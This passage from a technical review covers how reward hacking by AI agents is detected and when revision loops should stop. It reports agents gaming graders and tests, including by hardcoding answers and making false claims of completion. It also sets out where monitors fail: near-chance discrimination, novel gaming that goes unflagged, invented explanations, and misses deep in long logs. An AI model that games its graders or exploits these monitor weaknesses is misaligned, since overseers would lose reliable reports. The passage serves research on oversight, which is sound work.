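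The researchers then tested whether a model could reproduce these labels from the task, the log and the final score. They appear to have used 40 gaming logs and 40 honest ones, with three attempts at each. The model was right 36.4% of the time. By majority vote, it missed 65% of the gaming logs and flagged 62.5% of the honest ones, which gives a discrimination (J) of −0.28. A weak monitor probably doesn't explain this result, because the study used Claude Opus 5 for its model calls, which is newer than GPT-5.4.

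The monitor flagged 62.5% of honest logs but only 35% of gaming logs, a larger difference than chance would usually produce. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the log alone doesn't contain enough information, but a monitor with no useful information would flag both kinds at about the same rate. Either the honest logs looked more suspicious than the gaming ones, or the model and the annotators disagreed about what counts as gaming.

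### Honest failures as the harder comparison

The two studies conflict partly because they chose different honest logs. *Terminal Wrench* compared gaming with honest successes. It left out 1,216 runs in which an agent solved the task properly despite being told to cheat, and 1,441 runs that earned no reward. Both groups would have been harder to tell from gaming because those agents had received the same instruction. *BenchShield* drew its honest logs from benchmarks where many tasks had known weaknesses, and an honest run on such a task can resemble a gaming run.

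*Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) directly tested monitors on honest failures. An agent had to match orders with delivery records, and it could see and inflate a completion score. A program labelled each run by replaying the agent's actions, undoing the suspected manipulation and recalculating the score. If the score dropped, the manipulation had inflated it.

In each of three scripted runs, the agent completed only half of the work correctly but received a visible score of 1.0. Undoing the suspected manipulation lowered the scores of the two gaming runs to 0.5. The third run contained only honest mistakes, so there was nothing to undo and its score stayed at 1.0. Comparing the visible score with real progress would not have distinguished the gaming from the honest mistakes.

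The main experiment used 60 runs by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. The runs included 14 attempts at gaming and 35 honest failures. The monitors in this table received the full log and a list of what each step had changed.

| Monitor | Gaming attempts flagged | Honest failures flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt naming two forbidden actions | 13 of 14 | 20 of 35 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt defining gaming by its effect | 4 of 14 | 0 of 35 | 0.64 |
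| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, prompt defining gaming by its effect | 9 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 0.80 |
| Two fixed rules | 14 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 0.98 |

The AUROC column shows how well each method separates the gaming attempts from the 29 honest failures whose scores exceeded their real progress. Changing the prompt made the small monitor stricter or more lenient but hardly helped it tell the two apart. Gemini did better, but with only 14 gaming attempts, the 95% interval for its AUROC is wide, from 0.66 to 0.93. The rules did best because they check for the same two forbidden actions that the labels are based on.

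A further experiment suggests the small monitor wasn't reacting to inflated scores. It flagged 48% of 162 honest failures and 35% of 113 honest successes when given the prompt that named the forbidden actions. In nearly all of those failures, the visible score was lower than the agent's real progress because the agent had done work without marking it complete.

Whether a monitor detects gaming may also depend on how the gaming arises. The agents in *Terminal Wrench* gamed the tests because a prompt told them to, while a self-critique loop would usually do so unprompted. Kezendirane cites research in which monitors trained on prompted gaming often failed to recognise gaming that emerged during training.

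### The evidence a monitor needs

A monitor can detect gaming without the log if the final output contains the evidence. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems and full access to the visible tests. A model then read each problem and the agent's final program, but not the log, and judged whether the program was a real attempt. Across 308 programs from two agents, GPT-5 as the judge missed no known gaming on problems with sound tests and raised one false alarm. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no errors on these problems. When agents gamed the tests, they typically hardcoded the answers, which is visible in the code.

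These results rest on very few cases. The researchers confirmed 12 instances of gaming, and their published rates imply that only four occurred on problems with sound tests. A monitor that misses half of all gaming would have about a 1 in 16 chance of catching all four. Human reviewers also looked mainly at programs that an automatic check had flagged, so gaming that every check missed would have counted as honest work.

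Monitors do much worse when the evidence lies outside the text. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied agents that claim to have completed a task when they haven't. For example, a customer-service agent reports issuing a refund, but the database has no record of it. Such a claim may be an honest mistake, so detecting it isn't the same as detecting gaming. But a grader in a self-critique loop will still reward such claims if it accepts them as true. One example is the bridge summary's claim that every figure was checked.

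Advani used five different prompts to ask five models whether the agent had completed its task. The models' AUROC for telling false claims from real successes never exceeded 0.65, even when they received the full task specification. Confident closing language in a log raised their completion scores by 0.27 to 0.36 points on a scale from 0 to 1, whether or not the action had succeeded.

A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks not seen in training. The comparison favours the classifier because it, unlike the models, had learned from labelled logs from the same benchmark. The labels also depended partly on phrases in the agents' closing messages, but the classifier wasn't just recovering the labelling rule, since removing the 30 most predictive words from its vocabulary changed its AUROC by only 0.001 in a separate test. Advani recommends such classifiers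 for choosing which logs to inspect.

The study's result on a second benchmark, AppWorld, is more dramatic but less informative. The models' best AUROC was 0.54. Every log in that comparison came from a failed task, and the agent claimed success in half of them and admitted failure in the other half. A model that correctly answered "not completed" every time would have little basis for ranking one group above the other, so its AUROC would be about 0.5. The result therefore doesn't show that the models misjudged whether the tasks were complete.

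Records from outside the log can supply evidence that the log lacks. The full *BenchShield* system also uses records of which files the agent changed, what the grader received and where the final score came from. It reached a verdict on 126 of 144 runs, and 96% of those verdicts were right. It flagged 50 of the 60 gaming runs and 3 of the 84 honest ones, counting undecided runs as unflagged.

The contrast between 96% and 36.4% probably exaggerates the value of these records, because the two tests used different runs. In the test of the full system, the gaming runs were replays of known cases, and 34 of the honest runs only executed the task's reference solution. Checking the records alone takes less than two minutes and requires no model calls, while the complete procedure costs $5 to $10 per run.

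For a self-critique loop, the nearest equivalents are the grader's full prompt, its raw output, and tool results that the software recorded directly. A monitor that reads only the model's account of a test run can't determine whether the test passed. In the bridge example, it would also need the inspection report to detect that "may be corroded" had become "is corroded".

More evidence doesn't always help, though. Kezendirane gave monitors either the plain log or the log with a list of what each step had changed. With the list and the stricter prompt, the small monitor caught 13 gaming attempts instead of 10, but its false alarms on honest failures rose from 10 to 20. Gemini, given the same list and prompt, caught 6 attempts instead of 10. The list contained almost everything needed for a correct verdict, so the monitors evidently failed to use it well.

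### Different definitions of gaming

A monitor can also appear wrong because it defines gaming differently from the people who labelled the logs. *BenchShield* counts an attempt as gaming even if it gains nothing, and also counts a correct answer if the agent obtained it in a forbidden way. In many of its cases, the agent tried to exploit a weakness that the grader didn't have. The annotators could settle these cases only because they had records of the grader and its output. By contrast, the gaming logs in *Terminal Wrench* all show the agent getting past the tests.

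A monitor that looks for successful gaming would therefore miss many of *BenchShield*'s cases, especially if its input includes a final score of zero. This doesn't explain why the monitor flagged 62.5% of the honest logs. It may have flagged minor rule-breaking or abandoned shortcuts that the annotators had excused. Zheng and colleagues mention that benchmarks differ in how they treat both, but there is no evidence that these cases caused the false alarms.

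*EvilGenie* gives a clearer example of disagreement over definitions. In nine of its problems, the tests rejected some valid answers or broke the stated rules, so an agent could sometimes pass only by tailoring its program to the tests. GPT-5 disagreed with the human verdict on four of the 18 programs for these problems. Gabor and colleagues describe nearly all of these disagreements as borderline cases in which GPT-5's classification was reasonable.

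The definition of gaming matters most when a loop finds a new way to game its grader. Kezendirane scripted 25 runs with a form of gaming that no prompt mentioned. Gemini usually described the agent's actions correctly but flagged none of the runs, even when the prompt defined gaming as any action that raises the score without real progress. The two fixed rules also missed every run. The small Llama monitor, reading the plain log, flagged all 25 runs and none of 25 similar runs that failed without gaming. But all 25 of its explanations described actions the agent hadn't taken, so a reviewer who checked them would have had good reason to dismiss the alarms.

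All these runs came from one script, so they are closer to a single example than to 25 independent ones. They still show that a monitor's flags and its explanations need separate checks. Kezendirane suggests asking the monitor to recalculate the score without the questionable action, but hasn't tested this.

### Locating the steps at fault

If a monitor flags a log without showing where the gaming is, a reviewer may have to read hundreds of steps to find it. HackBench, a benchmark by Li and colleagues, tests whether a monitor can identify the exact commands involved in gaming. It contains 169 logs of agents doing machine-learning research. The gaming arose naturally in 41 of them. For the other 128, a model inserted gaming into an honest log and adjusted the later results to match. Two other models checked the insertions, and people decided the cases where those models disagreed.

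The typical log has 264 commands and more than a million characters, but only one command at fault. These are the scores for four of the eight monitors in the study:

| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.7% | 72.6% | 64.9% |
| Muse Wonder | 67.9% | 65.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 68.6% | 53.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4% | 33.0% | 32.3% |

These scores count commands, not whole logs. F1 can be lower than both precision and recall because the benchmark calculates all three for each log before averaging. If a monitor has 100% precision and 10% recall on one log, and the reverse on another, its average precision and recall are both 55%, but its average F1 is 18%.

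The best monitor does far better than a rule that flags every command, which would have an average precision of 4.4%. Its F1 may understate how useful it is, because the monitor gets no credit for flagging the command next to the one at fault, even though a reviewer who looked there would probably find the problem.

The benchmark is also easier than real monitoring in other ways. A model first screened the logs for natural gaming, so the benchmark may lack cases that models tend to miss. Every log also contains gaming, so the scores don't measure how often a monitor would flag a log that has none.

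Reading only part of a long log saves money but risks missing the gaming. In *BenchShield*'s collection, the typical first attempt at gaming came 60% of the way through the run, after a period of legitimate work, and the first success came at 76%. Monitors can also miss problems when they read the whole log at once. According to a study by Martin and Roger that Kezendirane cites, monitors missed subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often when the actions followed 800,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of harmless activity.

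### Dating the start of gaming in training

Some gaming is hard to see in any single step because it develops gradually. The best evidence on detecting such changes comes from training, not from a revision loop. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on instruction-following and medical questions, with a larger model grading the answers against written criteria.

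The researchers deliberately gave the grader a known weakness:

training score = clean score + 0.5 × bonus

The bonus is 1 if the answer contains a chosen feature, such as self-praise or certain words, and 0 otherwise. The researchers recorded the clean score separately, so they could see when the model began to exploit the bonus. They dated the onset to the first training step at which the average gap between the scores with and without the bonus had passed one threshold and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature had passed another. They repeated this with 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common step.

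Gaming began in six of eight training runs, between steps 68 and 478. The detectors had access to the questions, answers, grading criteria and training scores, but not to the clean scores or the chosen feature.

| Detector | Onsets detected | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built agent | 6 of 6 | 120 steps |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus | 6 of 6 | 274 steps |
| Fixed monitor that reads each step separately | 3 of 6 | 217 steps on the three it detected |

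The purpose-built agent compares early answers with late ones, guesses which feature is spreading, counts how often it occurs, and narrows down the onset. Its errors across the six runs totaled 120 steps, 82 of them from one run in which the onset was unclear and ranged from step 301 to step 443 depending on the thresholds. In the other five runs, it was wrong by fewer than eight steps on average.

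The fixed monitor probably failed because one answer with some self-praise looks normal, and the change becomes visible only when self-praise spreads from a few answers to most of them. Access to the training score didn't help: a second version of the monitor had it and also missed three onsets. All six runs contained gaming, so this comparison doesn't measure how often the detectors would raise false alarms.

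In a self-critique loop, a monitor could similarly compare the first draft with the last instead of judging each draft alone. One loop has too few rounds to reveal a trend, but a developer could pool hundreds of loops by round number and look for features that become more common. Some evidence suggests that comparison also helps with individual logs. Kezendirane cites work by Deshpande and colleagues in which comparing logs with one another raised the best model's detection of gaming in code from 45% to 63%.

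### How many flags are correct

Detection rates don't tell a developer what share of the flagged logs contain gaming, because that also depends on how common gaming is. If p is the share of logs with gaming, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

precision = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 logs contain gaming and that the monitor wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones, or 45 logs. At *Terminal Wrench*'s detection rate of 82% with the reasoning visible, the monitor would catch 82 of the gaming logs, so 82 of its 127 flags (65%) would be correct. With only the actions visible, the detection rate drops to 44%, so 44 of 89 flags (49%) would be correct.

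| Share of logs with gaming | Precision at 82% detection | Precision at 44% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 8% |
| 10% | 65% | 49% |
| 50% | 94% | 90% |

About 61% of the logs in the *Terminal Wrench* test and 69% of those in *BenchShield*'s collection showed gaming, but gaming may be much rarer in ordinary use. On *EvilGenie*'s problems with sound tests, the two agents gamed the tests in 0.7% and 2.1% of cases. When gaming is this rare, most flags would be false alarms, even if the model reading the log could see the agent's reasoning.

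The 5% false-alarm rate is also optimistic for most loops, because it was measured on honest successes. Suppose a tenth of the logs contain gaming and the model reading them detects 82% of those. If honest failures raised the false-alarm rate to 20%, the share of flagged logs that contain gaming would fall from 65% to 31%.

An unflagged log may still contain gaming. In the example with 1,000 logs, 18 of the 873 unflagged logs (2%) would contain gaming at 82% detection, and 56 of 911 (6%) would at 44% detection. With the error rates from *BenchShield*'s log-only test, flagged logs would be less likely to contain gaming than unflagged ones (about 6% compared with 16%).

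A developer needs to measure a monitor's error rates on logs from the same loop it will monitor, including logs where the model failed without gaming the grader. If the monitor won't see the model's reasoning once deployed, the developer has to remove the reasoning from both honest and gaming logs in the test. The developer also needs to check a random sample of unflagged logs, because reviewing only flagged logs can reveal false alarms but not gaming that the monitor missed.

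## When should the loop stop, and which draft should be kept?

A loop that never games its grader can still turn a right answer into a wrong one. Whether to run another round depends on how likely the current draft is to be right, how often revision fixes a wrong draft, and how often it breaks a right one.

### Evidence that revision damages correct answers

Huang and colleagues found that self-correction can lower accuracy when no labels show when to stop. *Learning from Mistakes via Cooperative Study Assistant for Large Language Models* (2023) reports a similar result. In its test of Self-Refine, performance fell after two rounds. The feedback step almost never identified correct answers as correct, so the loop kept revising them.

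*One Step Forward, Two Steps Back*, a 2026 study, found a similar problem with Self-Refine on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Critics reported flaws in working code, and the reviser introduced bugs while trying to fix them. The loop didn't reliably raise the share of problems solved and often lowered it. Using a smaller, cheaper model as the critic made this worse and raised the total cost, because the small critic kept triggering more rounds.

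In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite repeatedly look for bugs in C++ programs, with no tests and no memory of earlier versions. In runs that started from correct programs and made one small edit per round, a round broke a working program 29.3% of the time and fixed a broken one 6.2% of the time. When the model rewrote the whole file instead, the figures were 16.5% and 4.0%.

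Newer models do this too. Snorkel AI, a company that develops data for training AI, reports that five critique rounds took Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 98.1% to 56.9% on easy tasks, meaning those where the model first scored 75% or higher. o4-mini fell from 94.2% to 78.4%. Some decline is expected by chance when tasks are selected for a high first score, but hardly Claude's 41 points. However, this is a vendor's own experiment, and only eight tasks got worse for Claude and five for o4-mini.

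The results for the latest reasoning models are more encouraging. In *SIRIS*, Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the output of a flawed simulator and asked which of four designs for a computer system was best. The flaw made the simulator's recommendation wrong in half of the 58 problems. Each model then reviewed its choice. Over three attempts at every problem, the review corrected 31 of GPT-5.6 Sol's choices and introduced 10 errors, a gain of 12 percentage points. It corrected 17 of GPT-5.6 Terra's choices and introduced 15 errors, a gain of 1 point. GPT-6 Astra improved mainly by accepting valid recommendations it had initially rejected.

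These gains may not come from reconsideration, because the review prompt pointed the models towards the simulator's limitations and let them open files they had skipped. GPT-5.6 Sol read the flawed code at some point in 80% of conversations but in only 4% of first turns, so much of its improvement could come from evidence it hadn't seen before.

Loops that run the code do better. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) fed error messages back to seven models for up to five attempts, and all seven improved. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini kept improving from round to round, while models without reasoning levelled off early. A program that passes its tests produces no error message, so little in such a loop prompts the model to change it.

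### The break-even point

The repair rate, α, is the chance that a round turns a wrong draft right. The damage rate, β, is the chance that it turns a right draft wrong. If Q is the share of drafts that are right before a round, the share afterwards is

Q′ = Q(1 − β) + (1 − Q)α

The first term counts right drafts that survive, and the second counts wrong drafts that the round repairs. Q stops changing when repairs and damage balance, which happens when (1 − Q)α = Qβ, or

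Q* = α / (α + β)

With α = 0.4 and β = 0.2, this fixed point is 0.667. Here is what happens to two sets of drafts, one weak and one strong:

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak first drafts | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Strong first drafts | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

Each round multiplies the distance from the fixed point by 1 − α − β, which is 0.4 here. The loop improves weak drafts and harms strong ones, and most of the change comes in the first two rounds.

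In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) measured both rates in 29 models with public weights, using a single round of revision without outside evidence. Two of the results show why the starting point matters. The break-even row is calculated from Zhang's counts.

| | Llama-3.1-8B, maths word problems | Llama-3.1-70B, yes/no reading questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right before revision | 17.4% | 89.3% |
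| Repair rate | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Damage rate | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Break-even point | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Change in accuracy | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

Revision still hurt the larger model, even though it had the same repair rate and a much lower damage rate, because the accuracy of its first answers was above the break-even point. Across all the models, revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on the reading questions, 10 of 28 on the maths problems and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect.

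Better models therefore need very low damage rates for revision to help. If 95% of first drafts are right and the repair rate is 35%, revision raises accuracy only when the damage rate is below 1.8%. Phi-4-reasoning-plus came close to breaking even on the maths problems. It began with 1,220 of 1,319 right, repaired 27 of the 99 wrong answers and broke 31 of the right ones, for a net loss of four. About half of its first attempts hit a limit on reasoning length, so it might do better with a higher limit.

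### How VRR-Stop decides

The break-even point applies to individual drafts as well as to averages. If a draft's chance of being right is above α/(α + β), another round is expected to do more harm than good. *Looping Is Not Reliability* (Gao, Yang and Yang, 2026) and *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) both derive this threshold, and the second paper bases a stopping rule on it, called VRR-Stop. Because a draft's chance of being right is unknown, VRR-Stop estimates it from repeated votes.

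1. Before any votes, the estimate is the share of first drafts that were right in a labelled sample. Call it p.
2. The grader judges the same draft M times (eight in the main experiments), answering accept or reject each time. S is the number of acceptances.
3. Bayes' rule combines the votes with the earlier estimate. With f as the false-acceptance rate and r as the false-rejection rate, the updated chance that the draft is right is

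   b = p(1 − r)^S r^(M−S) / [p(1 − r)^S r^(M−S) + (1 − p)f^S (1 − f)^(M−S)]

4. The expected gain from one more round is G = (1 − b)α − bβ. If G is zero or negative, the loop stops and returns the current draft.
5. Otherwise the model revises the draft. The estimate for the new draft, before its votes, is b(1 − β) + (1 − b)α, and the procedure returns to step 2. After five revisions the loop stops in any case.

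Suppose six of eight votes accept a draft, with f = 0.3, r = 0.2 and p = 0.5. A right draft would get these votes with a probability proportional to 0.8⁶ × 0.2² = 0.01049, and a wrong one with a probability proportional to 0.3⁶ × 0.7² = 0.00036. The chance that the draft is right is 0.01049/(0.01049 + 0.00036), or about 0.967. With α = 0.4 and β = 0.2, the threshold for stopping is 0.667, so the loop stops.

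| Votes to accept | Chance that the draft is right | Expected gain from another round | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 8 | 0.25 | +0.25 | Revise |
| 5 of 8 | 0.76 | −0.06 | Stop |
| 6 of 8 | 0.97 | −0.18 | Stop |

The break-even point depends only on the reviser. The grader's error rates affect how reliably the votes show which side of that point a draft is on. With a safer reviser, the same votes can lead to a different decision. In one of Wu and colleagues' settings, α was 0.423 and β was 0.020, which puts the break-even point at about 0.95, so a draft with five acceptances would go back for revision.

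### Estimating the grader's errors from unlabelled votes

The update requires the grader's two error rates. Estimating them normally takes labelled drafts, but Wu and colleagues do it from the votes alone. With the rates in the example, wrong drafts would receive an average of 2.4 acceptances in 8 votes, and right drafts 6.4. A chart of the vote counts for a few hundred drafts would have two humps, and the position of each hump would give one of the error rates.

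The expectation-maximisation algorithm finds the humps. It starts with a guess at the two acceptance rates and the share of drafts in each group. It then calculates each draft's probability of belonging to each group, uses those probabilities as weights to recalculate the rates, and repeats until the estimates settle. By convention, the group with the higher acceptance rate is labelled correct, so a grader with negative discrimination (J) would reverse the labels.

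On one set of 300 drafts with 16 votes each, the method's estimate of the acceptance rate was close for right drafts (0.91, when the true rate was 0.88) but too low for wrong drafts (0.23, when the true rate was 0.49). This is probably because some wrong drafts fool the grader nearly every time. They get as many acceptances as right drafts, so the algorithm groups them with the right drafts.

The method also still needs some labels. The repair and damage rates came from up to 300 labelled pairs of drafts, before and after a revision, and the starting estimate p also came from labelled drafts.

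### Results with mismatched and matching prompts

In the main test, Qwen2.5-3B solved 500 maths word problems and graded its own answers. Wu and colleagues changed a number or condition in the reviser's copy of each problem, while the grader still saw the original. In one case, a correct first answer of 75 dollars received four of eight votes. In the reviser's copy, "every 10 minutes" had been changed to "every 17 minutes", so the reviser answered 40 dollars, which received six votes.

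| Rule | Share right at the end | Average revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Never revise | 0.700 | 0 |
| Stop when more than half the votes accept | 0.690 | 0.92 |
| Stop when at least 85% of the votes accept | 0.562 | 1.92 |
| Always revise once | 0.246 | 1 |
| Always revise five times | 0.116 | 5 |
| VRR-Stop | 0.722 | 0.72 |

VRR-Stop finished 60.6 percentage points above five forced rounds, but never revising would have gained 58.4 of those points. The remaining 2.2 points could be chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.4 to 4.8. VRR-Stop's advantage over the majority rule was small but clearer, at 3.2 points.

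The mismatched prompt makes this an extreme case, with a damage rate of 0.786. Such a mismatch could happen in a real system, for example if the software drops part of the task from the reviser's prompt, but most developers would try to fix the prompt before tuning the stopping rule. With matching prompts, the same model had a damage rate of only 0.020, and five forced rounds raised accuracy from 0.740 to 0.875. VRR-Stop reached 0.845, so stopping early lost some of the benefit.

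Accuracy also fell sharply in two settings that Wu and colleagues don't label as mismatched. Over five forced rounds, it dropped from 0.798 to 0.150 on competition maths and from 0.812 to 0.372 on single tool calls. These loops revised every draft regardless of the grader's verdict, which an ordinary loop wouldn't do.

### When the votes carry almost no information

VRR-Stop failed badly with Llama-3-8B, again with mismatched prompts. Without revision, 80.3% of the answers were right. With VRR-Stop, 22.3% were.

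As a grader, Llama accepted 39% of right answers and 36% of wrong ones, giving it a J of 0.03. The two humps in the vote counts almost coincided, so the algorithm couldn't separate them. It estimated a false-rejection rate of 0.077, when the true rate was 0.609. More data didn't help, as the estimate from 120 drafts had been closer, at 0.27.

Consider a typical right answer, with three of eight acceptances. With the true error rates, those votes say almost nothing, and the chance that the answer is right stays at about 0.80. With the estimated false-rejection rate, five rejections of a right answer look nearly impossible, and the chance drops below 0.01. VRR-Stop therefore sends the answer to a reviser that breaks 94% of the right answers it receives. (Wu and colleagues write that the error inflates the estimated chance of being right, but their own formula gives the opposite.)

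The fallback, VRR-Guard, doesn't estimate any error rates. It keeps the best draft so far and replaces it only if a new draft gets at least five more acceptances out of eight. At the end, it returns the kept draft rather than the last one.

| Setting | J | No revision | Five forced rounds | VRR-Stop | VRR-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, matching prompts | 0.39 | 0.740 | 0.875 | 0.845 | 0.810 |
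| Qwen2.5-3B, mismatched | 0.46 | 0.700 | 0.116 | 0.722 | 0.742 |
| Mistral-7B, mismatched | 0.18 | 0.507 | 0.047 | 0.463 | 0.487 |
| Llama-3-8B, mismatched | 0.03 | 0.803 | 0.057 | 0.223 | 0.793 |

A margin of five out of eight is so strict that a first draft with four acceptances can never be replaced, because a rival would need nine. The fallback is therefore almost the same as never revising, which is safe when revision does harm but misses improvements when it helps. In the main test it did slightly better than VRR-Stop, the method it is meant to back up. However, Wu and colleagues chose the margin by trying nine values on the same seven settings they report, so the results probably overstate its performance a little.

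The VRR-Stop paper recommends checking J on labelled drafts before trusting the method, because the label-free estimate can fail without showing it. There is no safe minimum for J. On the single tool calls, J was only 0.07, yet VRR-Stop ended within 0.3 points of the same rule using the true rates, because few drafts were near the break-even point.

### Choosing among the drafts

Even without a good stopping rule, a loop can limit the damage by returning an earlier draft. Gao and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B revise faulty Python functions three times, whether or not they needed it. These are the results when the model received an up-to-date report of failed tests each time:

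| | Revision 1 | Revision 2 | Revision 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current program is right | 82.0% | 67.3% | 69.3% |
| Some program so far was right | 82.0% | 84.7% | 85.3% |

By the end, 16% of the loops had found a correct program and lost it. A perfect selector would have recovered all of those programs. Wang-Lin and colleagues also found that a loop could alternate forever between a correct program and an incorrect one. If such a loop returns its last draft, the result depends on whether the round limit is odd or even.

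Real selectors are less reliable. On the mismatched maths problems, returning the last draft with majority approval gave an accuracy of 0.504, because later drafts were worse and the grader still approved some of them. Returning the first approved draft gave 0.690 and returning the draft with the most acceptances gave 0.696, but neither was more accurate than keeping the first draft unrevised.

Picking the highest score is also risky because, if the loop games its grader, the highest-scoring draft may be the one that exploits the grader most. In the bridge log, this rule would return the draft from round 4 or 5, although the one from round 2 contained more correct facts. Requiring a margin reduces the effect of grading noise, but it doesn't help if the grader consistently overrates headings. In that case, the final draft should be chosen using a grader that didn't guide the revisions, or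 an outside check.

Gao and colleagues also tested the downside of protecting a good draft. Their guarded loop accepted a revision only if it passed an extra set of tests, and otherwise kept the last version that had passed. When the starting programs were correct, the ordinary loop broke 13 of 135 and the guarded loop broke none. When they were wrong, the ordinary loop repaired 100 of 135 and the guarded loop repaired 93. Overall, the guarded loop finished with slightly fewer correct programs (211 of 270, compared with 219), a difference that could be due to chance. Guarding makes the most sense when first drafts are usually right.

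A loop that keeps an old draft also needs to keep that draft's feedback. When Qwen2.5-14B was given a correct program with a failure report from an earlier, faulty version, it broke the program in 34 of 135 cases. When the report was on the correct program, it broke 4. In one example, the 7B model changed a corrected number back to the old wrong one every time. A loop that restores an earlier draft should therefore rerun the tests instead of reusing the latest report.

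### Fixed budgets, votes and confidence

Most loops use simpler rules than VRR-Stop, the simplest being a fixed number of rounds. *Self-Review Framework for Enhancing Instruction Following Capability of LLM* (2025) capped its loop at three because quality scores levelled off there while processing time kept rising. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* tested GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on code and found that 53% of the total gain came from the first revision. In between 38% and 49% of the cases that never recovered, the model produced the same wrong program ten times in a row.

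A small budget therefore loses little on average, but it can't prevent damage. In the mismatched test, one forced round cut accuracy from 0.700 to 0.246. A budget is safe only if the developer has checked, on labelled drafts from the same kind of task, that accuracy keeps rising through the last round the budget allows.

Stopping at majority approval adapts to each draft, and in the mismatched test it did almost as well as never revising. Requiring 85% approval did much worse (0.562 compared with 0.690). A stricter pass mark sends more correct drafts to the reviser, so it is the cautious choice only when revision is unlikely to make them wrong.

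The reliability of the check that approves a draft matters more than the pass mark. Gao and colleagues replayed several stopping rules on 900 of their recorded loops. When the model alone decided when to stop, it nearly always stopped after one revision, and 29.5% of the programs it accepted were wrong. When the visible tests also had to pass, 2.4% of accepted programs were wrong, and the share of all loops that ended with an accepted, correct program rose from 70.3% to 77.8%. The tests used to judge correctness came from the same benchmark as the visible tests, so the error rate with visible tests could be higher elsewhere.

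A third approach uses the model's confidence. Jin, Tanno and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Guided Self-Refinement*, describe CoRefine, which reads the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens as it works through a problem. At each position, it takes the 20 most likely tokens and computes

confidence = −(1/20) Σ log P(token)

When the model gives one token nearly all the probability, the other 19 have tiny probabilities, which makes this average large. CoRefine condenses the thousands of values from one solution into 16 averages. From these averages, a small neural network chooses whether to stop, re-examine the solution or try a different approach.

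How a model's confidence changes over time is more informative than its overall level. In two models, confidence was higher for correct solutions near the end but slightly higher for wrong ones near the beginning. CoRefine needed about 2.7 steps per problem and used roughly 1/190 of the tokens required for a vote among 512 solutions, with similar or better accuracy. When it stopped confidently, its answer was correct 92.6% of the time.

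That figure is hard to interpret alone because it also depends on how many answers were right to begin with. Between 67% and 72% of the solutions used to train the network were correct and labelled "stop". A network that always output "stop" would have been right about 70% of the time, compared with 83% to 84% for CoRefine's network on validation data. The system also needs token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide, and labelled examples for training.

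CoRefine's training labels don't account for the balance between repair and damage, either. Right solutions are labelled "stop", and wrong ones are labelled for more work. If a draft has a 40% chance of being right, the repair rate is 0.1 and the damage rate is 0.3, the expected gain from revising it is 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.3 = −0.06. It is better to stop, even though the draft is probably wrong.

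Confidence also fails on some tasks. *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding* (2026) describes a loop in which a model draws a box around an object in a picture and then adjusts it. The study tried stopping at the first box the model endorsed with enough confidence, and also tried keeping the box with the highest confidence. It concludes that the model couldn't verify its own boxes and that the loop made little use of the box drawn on the picture.

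Zhang tested a classifier that used the first answer and the model's confidence in it to decide, before a second draft existed, whether to keep the answer or ask for a revision. For Qwen2.5-7B on the reading questions, accuracy was 80.8% without revision, 72.3% with revision every time and 86.0% with the classifier. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on the questions about cause and effect, revision every time raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but there was no gain with the classifier. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the records don't establish that the test questions were fully separate from the training ones. They do suggest comparing any stopping rule with both never revising and always revising.

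### Where the model's assumptions break down

VRR-Stop treats the eight votes on a draft as independent, but a grader that misreads a problem once will probably misread it again. With the error rates from the worked example, eight independent acceptances would raise the chance that the draft is right from 0.5 to 0.9996. If the other seven votes repeat the first, the chance rises only to 0.73.

Using a different grader for some votes may not solve this. Gao and colleagues found that two sizes of Qwen2.5 often accepted the same wrong programs, with a correlation of 0.64 between their errors. A DeepSeek model made nearly independent errors but was a much worse grader. When each grader was set to accept 70% of programs, 24% of the programs the DeepSeek model accepted were wrong, compared with 4% for the larger Qwen model.

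The rule also assumes that the repair and damage rates stay the same from round to round. In the test with matching prompts, the repair rate fell from about 0.42 in the first round to 0.03 in the fifth, probably because the easy mistakes were fixed first. If the damage rate stayed at 0.02, the break-even point would fall from 0.95 to about 0.6. With constant rates, accuracy after five forced rounds would have been about 0.94, but it was actually 0.875.

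Repair rates vary between tasks, too. In *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, a failing program was 36 times more likely to recover if another of the model's first attempts at the same task had passed. A loop with an average repair rate of 0.4 may repair nearly every failure on some tasks and none on others. On tasks the model sometimes solves on its first attempt, a fresh attempt might work as well as a revision.

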